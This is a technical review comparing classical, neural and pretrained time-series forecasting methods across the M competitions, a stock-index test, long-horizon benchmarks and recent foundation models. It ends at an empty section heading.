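Simple exponential smoothing forecasts the latest level for every future step. The weight on the last value, α, lies between 0 and 1, and when α = 1 the forecast is persistence. With α = 0.3, the last value counts for 30 per cent of the forecast, the one before it for 21 per cent and the one before that for about 15 per cent. Holt's method adds a running estimate of the trend, and a damped version lets that trend flatten out. The Holt-Winters method adds seasonal factors.

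An ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model first replaces the series with its changes from one step to the next, repeating this if necessary until the result varies around a fixed mean. It then forecasts the next change as a weighted sum of recent changes and its own recent forecast errors. Persistence is the special case with one round of differencing and no weights. IMA(1,1) is an ARIMA model with one weight, on the latest forecast error. It suits a random walk obscured by noise and gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing. Automatic versions of ARIMA choose the number of weights using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter.

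Both methods take little compute and need only one series. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) still call ARIMA and related models strong baselines.

### One small network per series

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition of 2000. The series were mostly business and economic data, with 81 to 126 values each. They fitted every method to each series separately and held back the last 18 months for testing.

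The table gives errors for forecasts one month ahead. The symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the true value. The last column shows how closely each method fitted its training data; lower values mean a closer fit.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, automatic choice | 7.12% | 0.47 | 2.30% |
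| ARIMA, automatic choice | 7.19% | 0.47 | 2.59% |
| Feedforward network | 8.39% | 0.55 | 2.11% |
| Persistence, seasonally adjusted | 8.58% | 0.56 | 3.66% |
| Simple recurrent network | 9.48% | 0.54 | 1.98% |
| LSTM | 11.67% | 0.72 | 1.84% |

The LSTM fitted the training data best but forecast worst, which is a sign of overfitting. Even with only six units, it had about 200 weights, and each series had at most 108 values to fit them. The simple recurrent network did better than seasonally adjusted persistence on MASE but worse on sMAPE, so the two were roughly tied.

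The design put the recurrent networks at a disadvantage because their architecture was the same for every series, while ARIMA and exponential smoothing could change form from one series to the next. But it also favoured the networks, because Makridakis and colleagues chose the data transformations for the machine-learning methods based on a feedforward network's errors on the test months, a form of leakage. The result is convincing for small networks trained on one short series at a time, but it doesn't show how a network would perform with more data.

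### How a hybrid won M4

The 2018 M4 competition had 100,000 series, ranging from yearly to hourly. The organisers' summary, the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, reports that six entries used machine learning alone. None of them beat a benchmark that averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted last-value forecast. The winner, however, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM, and its sMAPE was almost 10 per cent lower than the benchmark's.

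Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains how the winning entry works. For a monthly series, it starts with exponential smoothing. Each series has its own level l and twelve seasonal factors s, which the method updates month by month:

l(t) = α·y(t)/s(t) + (1−α)·l(t−1)

s(t+12) = β·y(t)/l(t) + (1−β)·s(t)

The first formula removes the seasonal effect from the new value before smoothing it. The second adjusts the December factor, for example, according to how far the latest December value was above or below the level.

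Next, the method takes a window of recent values, divides each by the latest level and by its own seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. This brings values near zero whether a series is measured in millions or in single units. A stack of LSTM layers processes these windows in order and outputs 18 numbers, one for each month ahead. Most of the layers are "dilated", meaning they receive their earlier state from 3, 6 or 12 steps back instead of from the previous step, which helps them retain information for longer.

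The last step reverses the scaling. If n(h) is the network's output for h months ahead, the forecast is

ŷ(t+h) = exp(n(h)) · l(t) · s(t+h)

When the network outputs zero, the forecast is the level times the seasonal factor, which is exponential smoothing without a trend. So the network only has to learn how series differ from that forecast. With a level of 100 and a December factor of 1.3, an output of 0.05 raises the December forecast from 130 to 137.

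Training reduces the forecast error by adjusting the network's weights together with α, β and the initial seasonal factors of every series. A separate program that removed the seasonal pattern beforehand would probably have been least accurate at the end of the series, where the forecast begins. Smyl also penalised fluctuations in the level, and suspects that the entry might not have won without this penalty. The final forecast averages the forecasts from the last few passes through the data in each of several training runs.

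All series of the same frequency share the network's weights, except where the data is split to create variety. Sharing matters because a hundred monthly values may contain only two or three changes of trend, too few to learn when a trend is likely to flatten out, while thousands of series contain many. Each series keeps its own smoothing parameters, so a toy shop and a steelworks can have different seasonal patterns.

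Handling seasonality well also mattered. Smyl's earlier networks for the M3 data used a standard seasonal adjustment as a separate step. They beat classical methods on yearly series, which have no seasonality, but not on monthly ones. The M4 hybrid did poorly on daily and weekly series, and a later correction only brought it level with the best benchmarks there.

### A network without the classical parts

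The M4 organisers concluded that hybrids and combinations were the way forward. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, challenged this with a network that has no smoothing formulas and no recurrence. It consists of a long chain of small feedforward blocks. Each block receives a window of past values and produces a forecast as well as a reconstruction of the window. The network subtracts the reconstruction and passes what is left to the next block:

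x(k+1) = x(k) − x̂(k), and ŷ = ŷ(1) + ŷ(2) + … + ŷ(K)

Here x(k) is the input to block k, x̂(k) is the block's reconstruction of that input, and ŷ(k) is the block's forecast. Each block therefore receives what the earlier blocks did not reconstruct, and the final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts.

To rank entries, M4 divided each one's sMAPE and MASE by those of seasonally adjusted persistence and averaged the two ratios. N-BEATS scored 0.795, compared with 0.821 for Smyl's hybrid, 0.861 for the best entry classed as statistical and 0.915 for the best one classed as pure machine learning. Its lead over the hybrid is only 3 per cent, and the researchers developed it after the true values had become public, so they could not show that it would have won. The score also comes from a combination of 180 networks. But N-BEATS also beat Theta, the classical method that had won the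 M3 competition, on the full M3 collection, with an sMAPE of 12.37 per cent compared with 13.01 per cent. Neural networks can therefore beat classical methods even on the kind of data where the networks in the 2018 comparison lost.

Smyl reports that replacing the hybrid's recurrent layers with non-recurrent ones would have made it less accurate, but gives no figures. N-BEATS, a different non-recurrent design, can do at least as well, so M4 is better evidence that learning from many series helps than that recurrence does.

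Januschowski, Callot and colleagues (2019), in *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods*, argue that M4's division between machine-learning and statistical methods is tribal and does not reflect fundamental differences between them. On M4's hourly series, *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) found that simple off-the-shelf machine-learning methods beat the statistical ones and came close to the winner, so the poor results of the six machine-learning entries do not show that machine learning forecasts poorly in general.

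### Retail sales in M5

The clearest win for a recurrent network without classical parts comes from M5, a 2020 competition to forecast daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores for the next 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants had more than five years of history, along with prices, promotions and special events. The organisers scored forecasts at twelve levels, from one product in one store up to total sales, and gave more weight to series with higher revenue.

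The best of 24 benchmarks fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. Only 415 of 5,507 teams, or 7.5 per cent, beat it, and more than half of the teams forecast less accurately than persistence. These shares are weak evidence about neural networks, because the organisers don't know which methods most teams used. Also, 2,939 teams submitted nothing during the final phase, after the organisers had released another 28 days of data.

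An average of boosted-tree models, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, came first with an error 22.4 per cent below the benchmark's. The second-placed team also used boosted trees, but adjusted the forecasts to follow the trends that N-BEATS predicted for total and regional sales. A combination of 43 LSTM networks came third, with an error 20.2 per cent below the benchmark's.

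The LSTM entry predicted one day at a time. Its developers trained the networks on sampled predictions, not only on true past sales, which addresses the weakness of teacher forcing. Most products sell nothing on many days, and the loss function suited data with many zeros. The networks also received about 100 inputs, including prices, promotions, the calendar and the identity of each product and store.

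Part of the 20 per cent lead must come from these inputs, because the benchmark used only past sales. The organisers found that adding promotions and events lowered the error of one exponential-smoothing method by 6 per cent and of an ARIMA method by 13 per cent. Both methods still did worse than the best benchmark, so extra inputs alone do not explain the LSTMs' success. The networks could also learn from one product how others might respond to a price cut or a holiday.

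The lead was much smaller for individual products. Across the top 50 teams, the average improvement over the benchmark was 40 per cent for total sales but about 3 per cent for products, where sales are mostly noise. The LSTM entry had the lowest error of those 50 teams for products across all stores. Even so, a shop that uses such a network to restock single items should expect a much smaller gain than 20 per cent. The test also covered only one 28-day period. Another month could have changed the order of the leading teams, but it is unlikely to have eliminated such a large lead over the benchmark.

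Energy demand forecasting has some of the same advantages. Smyl notes that machine learning had already succeeded there, where there are often many long series with explanatory variables.

### Predicting tomorrow's S&P 500

A share index is a single time series, and its changes depend mostly on future news. If the index is close to a random walk, persistence, which repeats the last value, is close to the best possible forecast. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested whether recurrent networks could still predict the S&P 500's closing level for the next day.

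Their data run from January 2006 to July 2025. They used the first 80 per cent for training and tuning, and the last 966 trading days, from September 2021, for testing. The models received nine inputs: the latest close, five economic indicators such as expected volatility and unemployment, and three common measures of price momentum and volatility. The networks received these inputs for the past five days, and the linear regressions only for the latest day. The researchers tried 24 network configurations, half of them LSTMs and half simple recurrent networks (RNNs), and trained each one 30 times from different random starts, for 720 trained networks in total.

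The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) in index points for a leading configuration of each type. Lasso is a linear regression that sets unhelpful weights to zero.

| Model | Mean error | Standard deviation over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 |
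| Lasso regression | 54.63 | – |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 |

None of the 24 network configurations or five linear regressions had a lower mean error than persistence. Choosing the leading configurations by their test errors biases the comparison in the networks' favour.

Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten three-layer RNNs, which lowered the error to 53.71. The difference from persistence was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Their test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference in squared error, from about 1.5 per cent lower than persistence to 5.6 per cent higher. This rules out a large improvement by this model, but not a small one, which could still interest a trader.

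Having the models predict the level of the index may have hurt their accuracy, because the index rose well above anything in the training data. Predicting the change from the latest close would have let them start from the last-value forecast and learn only the departures from it. The study also tests only one index at a one-day horizon, and it includes no transformers.

### How published errors get so low

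Earlier studies of stock prices often reported large gains for deep learning. Sitaula and Opitz name three practices that can produce such gains even when a model has no forecasting skill.

One is smoothing the test data. Some studies use a wavelet filter to remove small, rapid fluctuations from the price series, then score the forecasts against the smoothed prices. To see the effect with a simpler filter, suppose the index is a random walk with daily steps of 53 points, and each price is replaced with the average of that day, the day before and the day after. The error of persistence falls from 53 to 31 points because averaging shrinks the daily changes. Consecutive smoothed changes also share two of their three daily steps, so adding two-thirds of the latest change to the last value lowers the error to 23 points. But today's smoothed price includes tomorrow's actual price, so nobody could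 make this forecast in time to trade on it.

Another practice is leaving out the persistence baseline. In the table, a one-layer LSTM beats the best linear regression by about half a point, so a study that compared only those two could report a success for deep learning.

The third is reporting the best of many training runs. The 180 runs of one-layer RNNs covered six configurations, each with a mean error above 56. The lowest error in any single run was 52.99, slightly better than persistence, but a researcher can only identify such a run after seeing the test results.

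Sitaula and Opitz estimate that the three practices together could lower the reported error from about 55 points to 34, which would look like a 36 per cent improvement on persistence. They did not run the models with each practice applied, so this estimate is less certain than their measured errors.

Charts can also make a useless model look convincing. Over the test period, the index climbed from roughly 4,500 to more than 6,000 points, while persistence had an average error of 0.8 per cent of the index. The persistence forecast is the true curve moved one day to the right. On a 20 cm wide chart of all 966 days, this shift is 0.2 mm, so the two lines seem to coincide.

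The correlation between predicted and actual prices misleads in the same way. It was 0.9973 for persistence and at least 0.9967 for every network configuration. Correlation measures errors against the spread of the index over the whole period, which works out at a standard deviation of about 720 points:

1 − ½·(53/720)² ≈ 0.997

Any forecast that stays near yesterday's price will score almost as high. A chart of predicted and actual daily changes is more revealing. Persistence appears on it as a flat line at zero, and a network that has learned only to repeat yesterday's price will produce a line that is almost as flat.

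## Do transformers beat a single linear layer?

With equal history windows, the best-known patch-based transformer has an MSE 11 to 20 per cent lower than that of a single linear layer on four standard datasets. A feedforward network without attention achieves at least half of that reduction, and on some datasets a carefully fitted linear model matches the transformer. Zeng and colleagues found that linear layers beat the transformers of 2022, often by 20 to 50 per cent, but they gave the linear layers a history window three and a half times as long.

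### The long-horizon benchmark

Most of this dispute concerns nine datasets.

| Dataset | What it records | Series | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Customers' consumption | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | How full San Francisco freeways are | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and so on in Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electrical transformers | 7 each | 1 hour | 17,420 |
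| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same kind of data | 7 each | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness in the US | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

ETT stands for "electricity transformer temperature", where "transformer" means the power equipment, not the neural network. The standard task is to forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead, or 24 to 60 weeks ahead for the illness data.

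The first transformers for these horizons were mostly attempts to reduce the computation that attention needs. Informer (2021) compares only some pairs of past steps. Autoformer (2021) separates a moving average from the remainder inside every block and replaces attention between single steps with a search for time lags at which the series resembles itself. FEDformer (2022) applies attention to the frequencies in the series. For forecasts of electricity use 96 hours ahead, the reported MSE fell from 0.274 for Informer to 0.201 for Autoformer and 0.193 for FEDformer.

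The papers that introduced these models also reported large gains over older methods, but all their non-transformer baselines predicted one step at a time, so errors accumulated. The transformers predicted the whole horizon at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected this difference explained most of the gains, so they tested the simplest models they could build that also predicted the whole horizon at once.

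### Three linear models against the transformers

The three linear baselines are a plain linear layer, DLinear and NLinear. Each applies the same weights to every series in a dataset separately, so the forecast for one electricity customer doesn't use data from the other 320. The table shows the mean squared error (MSE) for some of the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon.

| Dataset and horizon | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | Persistence |
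|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Electricity, 720 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.373 | 1.647 |
| Traffic, 96 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.449 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.515 | 3.647 | 0.588 |
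| Exchange, 96 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| Exchange, 720 | 0.643 | 1.033 | 1.195 | 1.447 | 2.478 | 0.823 |

The paper's headline improvements compare the transformers with the best of the three linear models, chosen by test error, which favours the linear side. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, for example, DLinear did worse than FEDformer while NLinear did better. But this choice does not explain the overall result, since NLinear alone had a lower MSE than FEDformer in all 36 combinations.

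The difference in history windows matters more. The linear models received 336 past steps and the transformers 96, which on hourly data is two weeks against four days. A four-day window doesn't include the same hour of the previous week. Zeng and colleagues defended the choice with a separate test of windows from 24 to 720 steps. The linear models improved greatly with more history on most datasets, while the transformers mostly stayed level or got worse. But the transformers ran with default settings, so one tuned for long windows might have done better.

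The linear models lose some of their lead when both sides get 96 steps of input. On ETTh1, the plain linear layer's MSE was 2 to 6 per cent higher than FEDformer's at the four horizons, though on exchange rates it was still far lower. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) ran DLinear with 96 steps and got errors of 0.195 on electricity and 0.648 on traffic, compared with FEDformer's 0.193 and 0.587. Adding calendar information lowered DLinear's errors only to 0.193 and 0.609. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from two studies, but on these two datasets the linear models' large win in 2022 seems to have come from the longer window. They still deserve some credit, because they could use the extra history, unlike the transformers of the time.

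### Shuffled histories and a dismantled Informer

If a model uses the order of past values, shuffling them should make its forecasts worse. The table shows the increase in MSE after shuffling, averaged over the four horizons.

| Model | Exchange | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | +27% | +81% |
| FEDformer | 0% | +73% |
| Autoformer | 0% | +57% |
| Informer | 0% | +2% |

On exchange rates, the most recent value contains nearly all the useful information, and shuffling the history moves that value to a random place in the window. Shuffling did not affect any of the three transformers, so they cannot have been relying on the most recent value. At 96 days, the linear layer had a lower error even with a shuffled history (0.133) than FEDformer had with the original history (0.161).

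Zeng and colleagues conclude that transformers preserve temporal order poorly. The evidence is strong for Informer but mixed for the other two transformers. On ETTh1, which has a clear daily pattern, shuffling the input raised their error almost as much as it raised the linear layer's.

Another experiment turned Informer into a linear layer piece by piece, with a fixed window of 96 steps. For forecasts 96 hours ahead on ETTh1, replacing attention with linear layers lowered the MSE from 0.865 to 0.613. Removing the feedforward layers and other components lowered it to 0.454, and a single linear layer reached 0.400. This is cleaner evidence than the main comparison because the window never changed, but it covers only Informer, the weakest of the three transformers.

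With 96 past steps as input and a horizon of 720 steps, DLinear had 140,000 parameters and took 0.4 ms per forecast, while an ordinary transformer took 27 ms. The transformers designed to reduce the computation in attention were even slower. FEDformer took 41 ms, Informer 49 ms and Autoformer 164 ms.

### Exchange rates and the last value

Persistence had a lower MSE on exchange rates than all five transformers in the study at every horizon. Its error was 31 to 45 per cent below FEDformer's. We would expect this if exchange rates are close to random walks.

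The linear models had little or no advantage over persistence either. By MSE, DLinear tied with persistence at 96 and 336 days, and did 6 per cent better at 192 days and 22 per cent better at 720. By MAE, persistence was slightly ahead at the three shorter horizons. DLinear's lead at 720 days is weak evidence because the usual test period, about 1,500 days, fits only two non-overlapping forecasts of that length. When Toner and Darlow retrained DLinear, its MSE at 720 days was 0.93, higher than persistence's 0.82.

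Newer models have not changed this. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained a small version of PatchTST, a stronger transformer, and its errors on exchange rates were 14 to 22 per cent higher than those of persistence. The original PatchTST paper left this dataset out.

### Patches and attention across series

PatchTST (2023) was a response to the linear models in which the transformer attends to patches of a series instead of single time steps. Each patch covers 16 steps, with a new one starting every 8 steps so that they overlap, and is turned into a vector. A patch can show a morning rise or an evening peak, which a single reading cannot. A history of 336 steps becomes 42 patches, so attention compares 1,764 pairs instead of 112,896. PatchTST also follows the linear models in forecasting each series separately with shared weights.

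iTransformer (2024) uses attention for a different purpose. A feedforward layer turns the whole history of each series into one vector, and attention then compares the series with one another. In principle, the forecast for one road sensor can draw on congestion at another.

PatchTST's published scores, which Yıldırım reproduces, use the same 336-step input window as the linear models did in 2022. At 96 steps ahead, PatchTST's MSE was lower than DLinear's by 7 per cent on electricity, 10 per cent on traffic and 14 per cent on weather. At 720 steps, the lead was 7 per cent on traffic and at most 1 per cent on the other two. NLinear was slightly better than PatchTST on ETTh1 at 720 steps.

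Moretti and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They tuned the models with the same procedure, gave them the same calendar information and used a window of 336 steps (96 for a dataset of solar power output). The table gives the MSE at 96 steps ahead.

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| Linear, shared weights | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
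| Linear, separate weights per series | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| Recurrent network | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.390 | 0.200 |
| Feedforward network | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Plain transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |

PatchTST beat DLinear on all four datasets, by 11 per cent on electricity and up to 20 per cent on solar power. The errors varied far less than that across three training runs. Transformers can therefore beat a linear layer when both use windows of the same length.

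Attention explains only part of PatchTST's lead over DLinear. The feedforward network, which has no attention, achieved about three quarters of that lead on electricity, half of it on traffic and all of it on weather and solar power. On weather, the linear model with separate weights for each series had the lowest error. Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, also report that simple feedforward networks match or beat leading transformers.

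iTransformer's clear lead over DLinear comes from a test with a short window. With 96 past steps and calendar information for both models, its MSE was 15 to 33 per cent below DLinear's, with the largest gap on traffic. With 336 steps, DLinear came close to iTransformer's best short-window scores on electricity (0.140 against 0.139) and traffic (0.407 against 0.393). The original iTransformer also used calendar information, which the original DLinear and PatchTST did not. Removing it raised iTransformer's error on traffic from 0.409 to 0.444.

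Moretti and colleagues then replaced iTransformer's attention across series with a feedforward layer that processes each series separately. The error hardly changed on electricity, weather and traffic, and on solar power it fell from 0.208 to 0.194. iTransformer's accuracy on these datasets therefore did not come from comparing series.

### Four linear models that are nearly one

The linear side of the contest has acquired named variants of its own, each with a claim to be better than the last. Toner and Darlow proved that they are all ordinary linear regression or very close to it. For DLinear and NLinear, the reasoning appeared with the baseline formulas. RLinear, a later variant, subtracts the window's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, applies a linear layer and reverses the scaling:

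ŷ = μ + σ·[A·(x − μ)/σ + b] = μ + A·(x − μ) + σ·b

The division cancels everywhere except in the constant b, so the only new element is a constant that grows with the window's variability. As in NLinear, the weights that produce each forecast value sum to one. FITS converts the history into frequencies, multiplies them by learned weights and converts back, and each of these steps is linear. If the window is about as long as the horizon or longer, and FITS doesn't use its optional filter, it can represent exactly the same forecasts as a plain linear layer.

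The squared error of a linear model has a single lowest value, so models that can represent the same forecasts should learn the same weights. On ETTh1, the models' weights were almost indistinguishable after 50 passes through the training data. Solving the regression exactly gave a lower test error than gradual training in 23 of 32 dataset-horizon combinations, but the differences were mostly tiny, such as 0.385 against 0.386 or 0.387 on traffic.

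The differences were large in a few cases where the exact solution overfitted. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, the exact solution had an MSE of 0.900, compared with 0.619 for a linear layer whose training stopped early. Scaling each window first lowered the exact solution's error to 0.380. How researchers scale the data and limit overfitting can matter much more than which linear variant they pick. A paper that compares its model with DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS is using little more than one distinct baseline.

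These datasets may need fewer weights than a full linear layer has. *From HL to H+L-1 Parameters* (2026) describes a forecaster that nearly matches a full linear layer with only H + L − 1 weights, one for each possible gap between a past step and a future one. With a window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96, that is 431 weights instead of 32,256.

### How far tuning can move a model

Whether a model has separate parameters for each series can matter as much as its architecture, but papers rarely report this choice. Moretti and colleagues took a plain transformer with weights shared by all series and added a few learned parameters for each one, much as Smyl's M4 winner gave each series its own smoothing parameters. With 96 past steps, this lowered the MSE on electricity from 0.151 to 0.136. The improvement of 0.015 equals PatchTST's lead over DLinear on the same dataset with the longer window.

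The same change lowered the error on weather from 0.177 to 0.153 but raised it on traffic from 0.392 to 0.417. Separate weights for each series also help the linear models on weather and hurt them on traffic. Weather's series measure different quantities, such as temperature and humidity, while the traffic sensors all measure the same one, so sharing weights helps more on traffic. Some published models have parameters for each series and others don't, and readers often have to check the code to find out which. A model that needs separate parameters for each series also cannot forecast a new one until someone has trained parameters for it.

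Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, applied this kind of tuning to ridge regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the sum of squared weights, which limits overfitting, and still has an exact solution:

W = Y·Xᵀ·(X·Xᵀ + λ·I)⁻¹

Here X holds the training windows, Y holds the values that follow them, and I is the identity matrix. The researchers tuned the window length, its scaling, the use of artificially altered training data, and λ. They report that the tuned models beat transformers, feedforward networks and convolutional networks on six of eight datasets.

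The next table compares their errors with PatchTST's published errors at 96 steps. Judging by their size, the ridge errors seem to be for the same horizon.

| Dataset | Tuned ridge regression | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| ETTh1 | 0.369 | 0.375 |
| ETTh2 | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| ETTm2 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| Electricity | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| ETTm1 | 0.297 | 0.290 |
| Traffic | 0.379 | 0.367 |
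| Exchange | 0.081 | – |

Where ridge regression won, it won by 2 to 7 per cent. The windows in this comparison were also unequal, because ridge regression's was tuned for each dataset while PatchTST's was 336 steps. On exchange rates, the tuned ridge regression had the same MSE that Zeng and colleagues measured for persistence.

The search also showed that longer horizons do not always need longer histories, contrary to common belief. Doubling the horizon made the best window about 38 per cent longer on ETTm2 but about 12 per cent shorter on traffic and exchange rates.

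When every model is tuned thoroughly, it is hard to name a winner. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested eight leading models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They conclude that small changes to the setup or the error measure are enough to overturn the belief that newly published models keep advancing the field. Moretti and colleagues agree that tuning matters but argue that even a fair ranking of whole models doesn't show which component made the difference.

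### What a forecasting transformer represents

Yıldırım looked for an explanation inside PatchTST. Large language models appear to represent more features than their layers have dimensions by letting the features overlap. This is called superposition, and it is one suggested reason transformers handle language so well. If forecasting also required representing so many features, a forecasting transformer should show signs of superposition.

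Yıldırım first trained a PatchTST with one layer instead of the published three. Its errors were almost the same as the published ones on electricity and weather, but 5 to 8 per cent higher on traffic and up to 16 per cent higher on ETTh2. He attributes these gaps to using the same settings for most datasets. But traffic is also where PatchTST clearly beats linear models, so extra layers may help there.

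Yıldırım then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. If many features overlap in the layer, a larger dictionary should separate more of them and reproduce the forecasts better. He replaced the layer's activity with the reconstruction and measured the drop in forecast quality. Enlarging the dictionary from half the layer's size to four times its size changed the drop by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Multiplying the ten most active features by five shifted the standardised forecasts by about 0.03.

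The experiment supports Yıldırım's modest claim that a transformer can be competitive on these datasets without strong superposition. He examined one point in the feedforward part of a very small network and did not examine attention. A transformer that is larger or trained on richer data could contain more complex features.

### Weak models or uninformative datasets?

Transformers seem to add little to forecasting on these datasets. PatchTST beat a feedforward network by 3 per cent on electricity and 8 per cent on traffic, but had no advantage on weather or solar power. Removing attention between series did not reduce accuracy, and a regression with an exact solution matched PatchTST on most of the benchmark.

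Another reading is that these datasets cannot show what transformers are good for. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks with strong, persistent cycles obscure real progress. DLinear's weights show how strong the cycles are in the traffic data. It gave the latest value high weights when forecasting multiples of 24 hours ahead, and the highest at multiples of a week. It had learned something close to the seasonal naive forecast, which the 2022 comparison left out. Recent events matter little by comparison. When Zeng and colleagues moved the 96-hour input window back by four days, FEDformer's error on the 720-hour forecast rose by only 6 per cent on electricity and 2 per cent on traffic. If a fixed cycle accounts for most of what is predictable, a fixed weighted sum can capture it, and a more flexible model has little room to improve the forecast.

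The datasets also contain few series, and the models see all of them in training. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) argues that a linear model may suffice for one or a few fixed series but struggle when it must infer from the window alone what kind of series it is forecasting. The earlier mix of series with coefficients of 0.9 and −0.9 posed this problem. The results for PatchTST loosely fit this argument. In the equal-inputs test, it beat the best linear score from any of these studies by 9 per cent on traffic (862 series) and 4 per cent on electricity (321 series), but did worse on weather (21 series). Its 11 per cent lead on solar power (137 series) doesn't fit this pattern, but the window there was only 16 hours long, too short to include the same time the previous day.

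Zeng and colleagues tried to rule out a lack of data as the reason for the transformers' poor results by training FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of traffic data instead of about 1.4 years. Errors fell in most cases. But the smaller training set still had more than two-thirds of the hours and all of the sensors, so the result is weak evidence about training on thousands of varied series, as developers of pretrained forecasters do.

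The second reading is therefore plausible but mostly untested here, while the first is well supported only for forecasting a small, fixed set of strongly periodic series. A test to distinguish between them would compare the transformer with a tuned linear model on many kinds of series that were not in any model's training data, refitting the linear model to each one.

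## Do pretrained forecasters beat naive forecasts on new data?

On 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, the best pretrained forecasters had an average MASE about a third lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Their lead over good classical methods was smaller, roughly 16 to 23 per cent on a benchmark of 100 tasks. These tests mostly use values from before the models' release, so the models may have had information about the test period. Despite these averages, a classical or naive forecast still does better on some series, such as exchange rates.

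### How one network forecasts a series it has not seen

Smyl's M4 winner showed that a network can learn from thousands of series at once. Pretrained forecasters go further by learning from public series in many fields and then forecasting series they were not trained on. The training collection that comes with GIFT-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, contains about 230 billion values.

During training, the network receives part of a series and forecasts what comes next. An algorithm compares the forecast with the true values and adjusts the network's weights, repeating this over a huge number of examples. In zero-shot forecasting, a user then supplies the history of a new series, and the network returns a forecast without any further change to its weights. It has to infer from that history alone whether the series has a weekly cycle, a trend or neither.

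The original Chronos, from Amazon, forecasts much as a language model continues a text. It divides the values in the history by their average size, so that numbers from a corner shop and a power station fall in a similar range. It then assigns each value to one of several thousand bins and treats the bins as words. The network gives a probability for each bin coming next, and Chronos draws one, adds it to the history and repeats. Running this many times produces a set of possible futures, whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

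Newer models mostly don't use bins. Chronos-Bolt takes patches of the series as input, as PatchTST does, and predicts many steps at once. Most of the current leading models output nine quantiles for each future step, and the middle one can serve as the single forecast. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) also describes models that turn a series into a greyscale image or pass its numbers to a language model as text.

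The table lists five leading models as Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested them. The last column gives the maximum number of past steps each model received.

| Model | Developer | Released | Design | Parameters (millions) | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | October 2025 | Transformer | 120 | 8,192 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Google | October 2025 | Transformer | 200 | 4,096 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | August 2025 | Transformer | 11 | 4,000 |
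| TiRex | NX-AI | May 2025 | Recurrent (xLSTM) | 35 | 2,048 |
| Toto | Datadog | May 2025 | Transformer | 151 | 4,096 |

TiRex is built on xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, so a leading pretrained forecaster does not have to be a transformer. At least two of these models have newer versions, TiRex 1.1 and TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 lost to the seasonal naive forecast in the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues.

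### How large is the lead?

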